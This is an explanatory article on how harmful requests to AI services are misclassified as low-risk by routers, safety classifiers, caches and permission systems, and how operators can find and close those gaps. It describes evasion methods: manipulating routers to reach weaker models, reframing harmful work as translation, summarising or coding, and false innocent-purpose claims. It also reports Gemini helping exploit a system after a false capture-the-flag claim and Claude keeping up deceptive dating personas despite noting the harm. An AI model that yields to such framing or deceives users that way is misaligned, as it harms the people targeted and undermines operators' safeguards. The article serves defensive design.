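# Evading oversight by getting a request classed as low-risk

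## How requests are sorted by risk, and why the sorting can be gamed

Risk triage sorts requests to an AI service, or actions by an AI agent, by expected danger so that the operator can concentrate scrutiny on some of them. A triage classifier, which may be a trained model or a fixed rule, assigns the risk category. A low-risk category is any label that reduces the scrutiny a request receives, so a harmful request with such a label gets weaker checks than its content warrants.

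Triage works alongside other safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists five current practices: filtering training data, training the model to behave safely, evaluating it before release, monitoring its use, and controlling who has access. Triage is mostly part of monitoring, though its labels can also determine which model a user reaches.

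### Why services do not examine every request equally

Careful checking takes extra computing power, because a second AI model has to read the conversation while the first one answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built classifiers to guard against weapons-related misuse. An early version increased computing use by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage successor. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity rather than its text, scores every conversation. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a larger classifier, and the full system flags 0.05% of traffic for refusal. It uses roughly one fortieth of the computing that the team's single large classifier needed to read everything.

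The saving depends on the cheap stage giving uncertain scores to prompts it can't classify reliably, so that they go to a stronger stage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a three-stage pipeline that cost up to five times less than running the most expensive stage on every prompt. But on kinds of input missing from the training data, simple classifiers based on word frequencies classified some harmful prompts as harmless with high confidence, so the pipeline did not check them further.

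Delay matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of small actions in one task. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent can edit files inside the user's project without a classifier call, partly to avoid delaying routine work and partly because the user can review the edits later through version control.

Human attention is also limited. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were working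 in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, but the decline within sessions suggests that asking about everything wears people out.

Strict checks block people who have done nothing wrong. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that many legitimate users would find this frustrating. In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests.

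### Routers, safety classifiers and permission systems

Three kinds of component do the sorting, and their labels have different effects.

A router decides which model answers a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on conversation type, complexity, need for tools and the user's stated intent. Such routers exist mainly to save money and time, but the choice of model also affects safety. OpenAI tested both models by inserting known jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards, into prompts about non-violent crime. The reasoning model's answers stayed within policy 99.5% of the time and the fast model's 93.4%. A router can also sort by sensitivity. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that moved emotional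 conversations, message by message, to models better suited to them.

A safety classifier looks for dangerous content in requests, answers or both. Its label may lead to a refusal, a second check or a fallback, in which a less capable model handles the request. At launch, Anthropic sent Fable 5 requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company applies a further check to only some conversations, scanning them in real time and blocking unsafe output.

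A permission system decides whether an agent may carry out an action and whether a person must approve it. Claude Code's auto mode allows some actions automatically and sends the rest, including shell commands and web fetches, to a classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user.

The label itself can come from several places:

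- **The user.** Someone can state an intention to a router, or write a rule that always allows a certain command. By June 2026, Anthropic found, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created at least one rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, so auto mode sets the broad ones aside.
- **A tool.** Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file search, and calls to them skip the classifier.
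- **The model itself.** OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. The model's own reading of an action therefore determines whether the user hears about it.
- **A separate classifier.** This is the usual arrangement for safety classifiers, and the last step in auto mode.

The source of a request's risk label matters because a harmful requester can write the user's statement directly and can often influence how the model or a separate classifier rates the request.

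### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. Its classifier flags 15 of the harmful requests and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The false-negative rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier lets through, is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Recall, the share of harmful requests that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and always equals one minus the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks or flags, is 49 out of 980, or 5%.

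With a 5% false-positive rate, 49 of the 64 flagged requests are harmless. The harmless share grows as harm becomes rarer. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would break its harassment policy. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless turns would produce about 400 false alarms in the same 100,000.

Operators therefore have reason to reduce false positives, but doing so usually means missing more dangerous actions. Auto mode's classifier has a fast filter that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower stage that reconsiders only what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. The fast filter alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions. With the second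 stage added, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The second stage can only lower false positives and raise misses, because it can release actions the filter blocked but never sees those the filter passed. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases, but misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

### The two-category formula

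The effect of a wrong label on the whole system depends on the checks that follow it. Take a service with two categories. Let *p* be the probability that a harmful request gets the low-risk label, *H* the share of harmful requests that the checks on the high-risk category catch, and *L* the share that the checks on the low-risk category catch. Then:

chance of catching the request = (1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *L*

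With *p* = 0.3, *H* = 0.95 and *L* = 0.02, the service catches 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.671, or about 67%, of harmful requests. The other third get through, about 89% of them because they were classed as low-risk. Even perfect strong checks (*H* = 1) would raise the catch rate only to about 71%. An operator who tests only the strong checks will see a 95% catch rate and may believe that the service catches nearly everything.

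Here *p* is the triage classifier's false-negative rate on the harmful requests that people actually send. Measuring this rate on plainly worded test requests will underestimate it if people word their real requests to get a low-risk label.

They can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of getting the low-risk label, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating the same text often brings the same label, and some requests may never get the low-risk one, but a person who learns from each block can do better than independent attempts would. Once a request has the low-risk label, *p* no longer matters, and the remaining checks stop it with probability *L*. They stop 2% of such requests at *L* = 0.02 and half at *L* = 0.5.

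The table compares changes to the example, again treating the five attempts as independent.

| Change | Chance of catching one request | Chance that at least one of five gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None (*p* = 0.3, *H* = 0.95, *L* = 0.02) | 0.67 | 86% |
| Perfect high-risk checks (*H* = 1) | 0.71 | 82% |
| Fewer wrong labels (*p* = 0.1) | 0.86 | 54% |
| Better low-risk checks (*L* = 0.5) | 0.82 | 64% |
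| Fewer wrong labels and better low-risk checks | 0.91 | 39% |

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied this kind of behaviour since well before chatbots. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books that nobody read. The number of books would rise without the pupils becoming more able, so it would no longer predict how well pupils do.

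The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant has a true input *x* and may present a different input *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a Contestant whose true input would be rejected changes it only if some accepted input can be reached at a cost below 2. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct label of *x*, and has to choose *f* knowing that Contestant will respond this way.

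How well Jury can do depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, near-optimal method for "separable" costs, which roughly means that each state has a fixed price, however one reaches it, as with buying books. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on this model and restates that finding the global optimum is intractable.

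The paper also tests its method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs set to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, is expensive because the message then no longer serves its purpose. Even when there was little gaming and the cost estimate was well off, the method's classifier was more accurate than a standard one.

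In risk triage, acceptance means getting the low-risk label, and changing the input means task reframing, which is presenting a harmful request as an ordinary kind of task or as work with an innocent purpose. Anthropic reports that sophisticated actors do this in biology, where dangerous work can resemble ordinary research. As in the spam example, the requester can change the stated purpose in a few words without giving up the dangerous information they want.

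Hardt and colleagues do not consider keeping the classifier secret a robust defense, since details can leak and outsiders can often learn the rules by watching the outcomes. Secrecy can also hurt honest users. Anthropic at first applied Fable 5's restrictions on frontier AI development without telling the users affected. It later told Fortune (2026) that this had been the wrong tradeoff and that it would make the safeguard visible. A visible block lets wrongly flagged users understand what happened, but it also gives anyone probing the classifier a result to learn from.

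### Making the label harder to obtain, or worth less

Suppose a successful harmful request is worth *V* to the person making it. If high-risk checks stop the request with probability *H* and low-risk checks stop it with probability *L*, the low-risk label raises its chance of success from 1 − *H* to 1 − *L*. The label is therefore worth *V* × (*H* − *L*). Someone who cares only about success will disguise the request if that gain outweighs the effort and expense of disguising it. The operator can make a convincing disguise harder to produce, or narrow the gap between the two sets of checks by raising *L*.

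Basing the low-risk label on things that are hard to fake makes it harder to obtain. Hours of skilled work are one rough measure of that difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked across a set of dangerous questions. Against the older classifiers, which judged requests and answers separately, the testers found four, after an average of 27 hours each. When the classifier judged each answer together with the request behind it, they found one, after 100 hours. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. One evasion technique reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another reduced it to 49%. The difference matters because a requester would look for the disguise that reduces accuracy least.

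Stricter labelling also burdens people who make harmless requests. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) showed that when an institution adopts a more conservative decision boundary to resist gaming, it benefits at the expense of the people it classifies. Anthropic faced the same tradeoff in June 2026, when it trained a new classifier to block a reported technique for bypassing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

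Keeping useful checks in place for requests already classed as low-risk makes that label less valuable to someone trying to evade oversight. In the example above, raising *L* from 0.02 to 0.5 cuts the label's value from 0.93 *V* to 0.45 *V*, so some disguises are no longer worth the trouble. The checks also protect against the classifier's honest mistakes, which making it harder to lie cannot prevent. They can be expensive to run because most traffic is classed as low-risk, but activation probes need much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. An operator could therefore run a probe on every request, though it would still have to catch enough harm to raise *L*.

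## Finding every point where a label reduces scrutiny

An operator cannot strengthen the checks behind a low-risk label without knowing the label exists, so the first step is to list every component that gives some requests or actions less scrutiny than others. Safety classifiers are easy to find because their purpose is obvious, but routers, caches and other components that engineers add to save money or time are easier to overlook because their documentation describes them as performance features.

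### What to record

The inventory has one row for each sorter and answers four questions about it:

- Who supplies the label? A user who can tick a box has more control over it than one who has to mislead a trained classifier.
- What text does the sorter read? Requesters can shape anything they write, and a sorter that reads only the latest message cannot notice a request spread over several.
- What does the low-risk label save the requester? The answer should name the missing check, such as a second classifier or a model that refuses more reliably.
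- What happens when the sorter is unsure or fails? Some default applies, and it may be the lenient one.

Tests should also cover what happens when a filter fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for Azure OpenAI, if the filter is down or too slow, a request still completes without filtering, so every request is treated as if it were harmless. The response then contains an error message, which an application's developers will notice only if they have written code to check for it.

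The inventory should follow each path that a request can take, because the same model may have different checks on different paths. In a reply on Microsoft's support forum, Varshney (2025) told a customer that a custom filter attached to a model worked in the test window but did not trigger when an agent called the same model. One forum reply is weak evidence of how common this is, but an operator can easily check for it by sending the same test text through every entry point and seeing where the filter triggers.

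### An inventory for an imagined service

Imagine a company that sells a general assistant to businesses. Customers can use a chat window, a batch interface for large jobs, or a coding agent. The company's inventory might look like this:

| Sorter | Who supplies the label | What it reads | What the low-risk label saves | When unsure or broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost router | Trained model | Whole conversation, mainly the latest message | The large model, which refuses harmful requests more reliably | Borderline queries go to the small model, as does everything during an outage |
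| Guard selector | Small classifier | Latest message | Review by the larger of two safety classifiers | Unsure: the larger one reviews. Broken: only the smaller one does |
| Answer filter | Trained classifier | The answer | A block | After a timeout, the answer goes out unfiltered |
| Answer cache | Similarity score | Latest message | Every check on a new answer | A near match counts as a match |
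| Purpose menu at sign-up | User | The option chosen | Strict settings for biology and cybersecurity | A blank counts as "general business" |
| Saved permission rules | User | The agent's command | The action classifier | With no matching rule, the classifier runs |
| Batch interface | Calling program | Nothing | The answer filter, which engineers attached only to the chat window | There is no check to fail |

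The guard selector resembles SafeRoute, a system that *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes in its survey of routers. SafeRoute uses a large safety model only for inputs that look hard and a small one for the rest. It assesses each input independently, so it doesn't consider the direction of the conversation.

The cache stores earlier answers and reuses them for similar questions. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) points out that a reused answer bypasses every model and any check that might have caught a problem. In its test, the cache required a similarity of at least 0.98, and all 22 reused answers were wrong for the new question because the underlying facts had changed. The test was about accuracy, but in the imagined service the same weakness could pass an answer approved for a verified laboratory to a customer without that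 status.

The company should repair the batch interface first, since any customer can avoid the answer filter by using it. The purpose menu comes next because a user can give a false answer with one click. The cost router is harder to judge because a harmful requester benefits from its label only if the small model is less safe than the large one and actually receives harmful requests. The company has to measure both.

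### How a cost router picks a model

A cost router tries to send each query to the cheapest model that will answer it well enough. The simplest kind chooses between a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one. It estimates the probability *P* that the strong model would give the better answer to query *q*, then compares it with a threshold *α* set by the operator:

send *q* to the strong model if *P*(strong wins | *q*) ≥ *α*, and otherwise to the weak model

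Raising *α* sends more queries to the weak model and saves more money.

RouteLLM, a widely used set of open-source routers, learned its estimates from about 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and another 120,000 artificial examples. One of its routers uses matrix factorisation, a method that gives each model a score *δ* for the query. It converts the difference between the scores into a probability:

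*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*δ*strong − *δ*weak))

With *α* = 0.2, a two-point lead for the weak model makes *P* about 0.12, so the query goes to the weak model. A one-point lead makes *P* about 0.27, so the query goes to the strong model. Other RouteLLM routers get *P* from a fine-tuned language model or from the results of similar past queries.

Cost routers usually aim for the lowest cost that keeps average quality above a floor, a calculation that doesn't measure danger. Elbakoury and colleagues show how an average can hide complete failure in one category. Suppose the strong model is always right, and the cheap one is wrong only on one type of question about drug interactions, which makes up 1% of traffic and which it always gets wrong. Sending everything to the cheap model would still meet a target of 99% of the strong model's quality. Harmful requests are also a small share of traffic, so a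 router could mishandle all of them and still meet its target.

Some services instead use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a check decides whether to call a stronger one. The check normally tests whether the answer is good, so a clear and complete answer to a harmful question may pass.

The requester also writes much of the router's input. A router in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, analyses the developer's instructions, the user's message, the available tools and the conversation history. In a long conversation, it gives the most weight to the latest user message.

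### Where routers send harmful prompts

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) introduces the DSC ("Diverse, Simple, and Categorized") benchmark, which tests whether routers respond to a query's difficulty or only to its subject. The benchmark covers coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, general instructions, and privacy and safety. Many of the coding, mathematics and translation queries are deliberately easy, so a weak model can answer them as well as a strong one. The safety part has 50 harmful prompts from the existing AdvBench collection.

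The team tested three RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The table shows the share of queries each router sent to its stronger model.

| Router | Simple coding | Simple mathematics | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| BERT (a small language model) | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3 8B | 92% | 100% | 48% |
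| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 10% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% | 50% |

The BERT router sent almost all the simple coding and mathematics to the strongest model and 92% of the harmful prompts to the weaker one. It sent 75% of one harder set of coding questions to the strongest model, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it sent all coding and mathematics there is slightly overstated.

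The choice mattered because, in the safety test, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful prompt, while the strong model, GPT-4o, refused all the plainly worded ones. With this pair, even if nobody tries to trick the router, one that sends 4% of plainly worded harmful prompts to GPT-4o would let about 96% succeed, compared with about half for a coin toss.

Kassem and colleagues found that of 48 harmful prompts that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. They consider this a possible sign of a backdoor, a hidden pattern planted in the data. There may be a more ordinary explanation. Preference data records which answers people liked, and someone who asks a harmful question may prefer a model that answers to one that refuses. A router trained on these preferences would learn to send harmful questions to the more compliant model.

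The routers also relied heavily on vocabulary. When the team added mathematical or coding terms to queries on other subjects, an average of 98% switched from the weak model to the strong one. Although the switch was towards the stronger model, it shows that a router's decision may depend little on what a person is asking for.

The test used only fifty prompts and a few older model pairs, so it cannot establish how today's commercial routers behave. The team reported where Bedrock sent the prompts but not how the models answered, so the 10% figure does not show that Amazon's service gave harmful answers. An operator would need to run the same test on its own router and models.

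That test should measure safety directly, since the most capable model is not always the safest. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) compared 12 open-weight models on ordinary tasks and on security, which included refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first on security but ninth on usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth on usefulness but ninth on security. On security queries from sources not in the training data, the best existing router achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over choosing a model at random, and several others did worse than random.

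Their replacement, SCRouter, predicts usefulness and security separately. A small classifier estimates the probability *s* that the query is a security matter. The router then gives each model a quality score of (1 − *s*) × usefulness + *s* × security, and weighs that against cost. Suppose model A has a usefulness of 0.8 and a security of 0.3, while model B has 0.6 and 0.9. If they cost the same, the router prefers B once *s* exceeds 0.25. On the same unfamiliar security queries, SCRouter achieved about half of the possible improvement. But *s* is another label based on the user's text. A harmful request that looks ordinary gets a low *s* and goes to A, so the classifier needs its own row in the inventory.

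### Deliberate misrouting

Since 2025, security researchers have argued that the layer that orchestrates models needs its own integrity, meaning that its decisions should withstand manipulated input however safe each model is. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three threats to that layer. In cost escalation, an attacker alters simple queries to send them to an expensive model. In quality hijacking, the attacker sends difficult queries to a weak model so that users get poor answers. Both normally involve someone interfering with other people's queries. In a safety bypass, the user wants a harmful request to reach a model less likely to refuse it.

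The team measured safety bypasses on four RouteLLM routers with 250 prompts, made from 50 harmful questions asked directly and in four disguised forms. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B to 76%. The researchers set each router's threshold so that, before any manipulation, about half the prompts went to each model. With the most vulnerable router, which uses matrix factorisation, 42.8% of prompts got harmful answers at that setting. Manipulation raised that figure to 73.4% and the share of prompts going to Mixtral to 96.2%. The same kind of attack raised harmful answers from 45.2% to 52.4% on the BERT router and had almost no effect on the router built from Llama-3 8B, although a different attack raised that router's figure from 40.4% to 50.8%.

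These results closely match the two-category formula, where *p* is the chance that a harmful prompt reaches Mixtral, and *H* = 0.896 and *L* = 0.24 are the rates at which GPT-4o and Mixtral avoid giving a harmful answer. The formula predicts harmful answers to 43.2% of prompts when *p* = 0.5 and 73.5% when *p* = 0.962. The difference between the two models' rates accounts for nearly all of the increase in harmful answers.

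The thresholds also support the DSC finding. The researchers had to set the matrix-factorisation router's threshold at 0.103 to split the harmful prompts evenly between the two models, and between 0.160 and 0.262 to do the same for each of three sets of ordinary questions. An operator who chose a threshold from any of those ordinary sets would therefore send at least half the harmful prompts to the weak model without any manipulation.

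RerouteGuard checks queries for manipulation before they reach the router. The team trained a small language model on pairs of queries to recognise whether the two were of the same kind, normal or manipulated. The detector compares each new query with four known normal ones and blocks it if at least three comparisons suggest manipulation. A two–two tie goes through, so the detector is lenient by default in uncertain cases. The comparison takes about 0.009 seconds.

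The detector caught more than 99% of known attacks in tests on four sets of questions. The paper gives the average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. In a separate test on 11,421 genuinely complex questions, the detector wrongly flagged about 4%. Even at 2.5%, a service with a million normal requests a day could block 25,000 of them. It could send flagged queries to the strong model instead, but then cost-escalation attacks would succeed.

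A version that judged each query alone instead of comparing pairs wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal prompts on two of the four question sets. Using a vote of four routers to choose the destination hardly helped, because manipulations that worked on one router often worked on the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard against attackers who adapt to it, which *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) criticises detectors of this type for lacking. Attackers who could see only its scores never succeeded, but those with access to its internal workings succeeded about 30% of the time. Operators therefore have a reason to keep the detector's weights private, though they should not rely on secrecy alone.

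A larger limitation is that the detector looks for manipulation of the router, not for harm. The team trained and tested it on harmless questions with manipulative text added. A harmful request in ordinary language contains no such text, and the DSC results suggest that many routers would send it to the weak model. Even if the detector were perfect, a person could remove the manipulation and try again. In the experiment above, requests without manipulation got a harmful answer 42.8% of the time.

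### Making misrouting harder or less useful

One remedy is to base routing on information that the application controls, such as the type of account or the task declared by the calling program. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend this because a router that takes instructions from user text may let the user relax its rules. In the imagined service, the program that runs the batch interface could declare a job's task as sorting invoices. The chat window provides much less reliable information. Even when a task is declared, it describes what a feature is for, and users may still type something else into it.

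The main drawback is lost savings. If the router cannot use the trusted information to separate easy queries from hard ones, it has to send most of them to the expensive model to protect quality. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one is right 99% of the time, and the operator wants 98% overall. If the router cannot tell the queries apart, it must send 88.9% of them to the expensive model. At a price ratio of 25 to 1, the service then costs only about 11% less than using the expensive model for everything.

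Another remedy is an override that always sends certain categories, such as medical or security questions, to a designated model. The router's score and the user's wording cannot relax the rule once it applies. Elbakoury and colleagues give a formula for the resulting saving. If *φ* is the share of traffic that goes to the expensive model and *ρ* is the price ratio between the two models, routing reduces the bill by a factor of:

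*R* = *ρ* / (*φρ* + 1 − *φ*)

The table applies this to their hypothetical prices of $0.015 and $0.0006 per query, for a service with 2 million queries a month. It assumes that 2% of queries need the expensive model anyway and that the override covers queries beyond those 2%.

| Extra traffic covered by the override | Monthly bill | Reduction from $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,776 | 16.9 times |
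| 5% | $3,216 | 9.3 times |
| 10% | $4,656 | 6.4 times |
| 20% | $7,536 | 4.0 times |

An override covering 5% of traffic nearly doubles the bill but still saves most of the original $30,000. That seems a reasonable price for a narrow category of severe harm. But the rule has to be absolute, because if the router only adds a penalty for choosing a worse model, a large enough price difference can outweigh it.

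An override for security questions may also fail to trigger if a text classifier decides which requests qualify, because a harmful request can be disguised as routine work. *RADE* (2026) proposes choosing models partly by how severe a failure would be and allowing escalation after the model has answered, which gives the service another chance to catch such a request.

Outages and usage limits can also break the rule, because the system may send traffic to whichever model is available. Elbakoury and colleagues report load tests in which a cascade whose last model failed could return an earlier answer that its own check had rejected. For protected categories, the operator can make the system return an error instead, though this leaves some legitimate users without an answer.

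The remaining option is to give every model in the pool equally effective safeguards. When *L* equals *H*, reaching a particular model doesn't improve a requester's chance of avoiding a refusal. Even partial progress can help more than detecting manipulation. In the RerouteGuard experiment, raising Mixtral's rate of avoiding harmful answers from 24% to 70% would cut the share of harmful answers under attack from 73.4% to about 29%, while removing all manipulation would cut it only to 42.8%.

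Microsoft already applies a single content filter to everything that passes to or from Foundry's router, whichever model answers, and tells customers not to set separate filters for each model. But the router chooses among models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, whose training may lead them to refuse different requests, so a shared filter doesn't make them equally safe. Models with the same safeguards can also differ in ability, and some services use this difference deliberately by falling back to a less capable model for flagged requests.

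Equal protection costs money because the operator has to run the same checks on cheap traffic as on expensive traffic, and may have to remove cheap models that cannot meet the standard. Using the safest model for everything can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that the least harmful of 44 models refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A shared filter can also become a single point of failure if answers go out unfiltered whenever it times out.

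For most services, equal safeguards are the best starting point because they work even when the router is wrong for reasons nobody anticipated. Operators can add overrides for a few severe categories and use trusted data where the application has it. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that can prove a router chose an eligible model. This helps if someone has compromised the router, but it does not make a model safe enough to be eligible.

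The operator has to test safeguards again whenever the pool changes. According to InfoQ (2026), Foundry adds new models to the router's default pool unless a customer has chosen a fixed selection. Customers with a fixed selection get a new model only after adding it themselves, so they can test its refusals first. Each response also includes the name of the model that produced it. An operator who logs that name with the request's risk label can see which models answered requests that later turned out to be harmful.

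## What is known about harmful requests presented as ordinary tasks

Task reframing changes how a request looks while keeping its harmful aim. The requester can change the form of the task, for example by asking for a translation, a summary or some code. They can claim an innocent purpose, such as study or defensive testing. They can also split a harmful project into small requests, so that no single request contains all of it. Many real cases combine these methods.

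| What changes | Cue that misleads the classifier | Why the model may comply |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the task | The instruction names a routine job, or the text never mentions the harmful use | Its safety training may have covered mostly direct questions |
| Claimed purpose | A statement of innocent intent that the classifier cannot check | Helping people who really have that purpose is the right response |
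| Size of the piece | The text contains nothing harmful to detect | The model sees no more of the project than the classifier does |

### Misleading the classifier or weakening the refusal

A disguise can work in two places. It can earn the request a low-risk label, so that stronger checks never run, and it can make the answering model less likely to refuse. Let *p* again be the chance that a harmful request gets the low-risk label, and let *r* be the chance that the model itself refuses. Suppose an extra check covers only high-risk requests and stops a share *c* of the harmful answers that the model would otherwise give. If the extra check's errors are independent of the model's, then:

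chance of getting through = (1 − *r*) × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)]

The table uses invented values, with *c* = 0.9 throughout.

| Effect of the disguise | *p* | *r* | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| Misleads the classifier | 0.6 | 0.8 | 12.8% |
| Weakens the refusal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15.2% |
| Does both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 51.2% |

Misleading the classifier about a request's risk and making the model less likely to refuse it each make success three or four times as likely. Together they make it more than thirteen times as likely, because the effects multiply. An operator therefore needs to know whether the classifier or the model failed, since retraining one will not fix the other. Published evidence rarely separates the two. Tests on open models without a classifier measure only the effect on the model's refusals, while tests on commercial services usually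 measure the combined result.

### Changing the form of the task

*Cross-Task Defense* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early measurements. Defences at the time mostly targeted short malicious questions. The team instead tested what happened when someone supplied a long harmful document and asked for one of five routine tasks: summarising it, translating it, judging its sentiment, correcting its capital letters, or predicting whether one sentence follows another.

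The team trained two small open models from Meta, Llama 1 and Llama 2, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 10 to 2,000 examples of refusing to process a harmful document. In one experiment, all the refusal examples used a single type of task, and the team tested the model on the other four. With ten refusal examples, both models processed at least 93% of the harmful documents. The table shows the share they processed after more training, where lower percentages are safer.

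| Form used in training | Llama 1, 500 examples | Llama 1, 2,000 examples | Llama 2, 500 examples | Llama 2, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 57.5% | 22.0% | 38.0% | 46.3% |
| Judging sentiment | 41.8% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| Translating | 36.3% | 34.0% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Correcting capitals | 49.3% | 41.3% | 59.5% | 65.3% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 34.5% | 33.5% | 62.3% | 59.0% |

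When models were trained to refuse harmful requests in one task, the refusal only partly carried over to other tasks, and more training examples did not always help. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on summarising protects the other tasks best. That holds for Llama 2, but for Llama 1 only with 2,000 examples. With 500, summarising was the worst of the five tasks to train Llama 1 on.

Requests to correct capitalization were especially hard to defend against. After training on 500 examples of refusing to do this for harmful documents, Llama 2 still processed 75% of them. Spreading the same number of examples across all five types of task cut this to 30%.

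Some of the apparent safety came from refusing too much. After training on 1,000 refusals to summarise, Llama 1 summarised only 22% of ordinary news articles, compared with 98% for Llama 2. An operator who tested only harmful documents would not have seen this difference.

The models tested were small and are now several generations old, and the test set had only 100 harmful documents. The experiment also measured only refusals and did not include a triage classifier. Even so, it shows that a model that usually refuses harmful direct questions may still translate or summarize harmful documents, so each form needs its own test, with harmless documents alongside the harmful ones. Some failures to refuse are also more serious than others. A summary may add little because the user already has the document's contents, while a translation may let them use something they could not read.

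Coding requests are different because the text may contain no harmful material. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two linked units, associated with Iranian security agencies, that used Claude in surveillance work. The company disrupted the operations covered in the report between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. The units obtained tools for identifying users of messaging services, a malicious browser extension and part of a case-management system. A classifier that checks for named targets or political language will find little of either in a request to process data or repair a web page.

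Role-play can also hide a harmful use. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude ran many of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

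Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, it identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but continued anyway. A better classifier label might have triggered another check in those cases, but the model had already recognised the problem and failed to act on it.

### Claiming an innocent purpose

The text of a request seldom shows whether its stated purpose is true. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked user who asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weaknesses in a system that had already been compromised. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people break into systems set up for practice. This time Gemini gave information that could help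 exploit the system. According to Google, the user kept making the same claim for several weeks to get help with phishing and other attacks.

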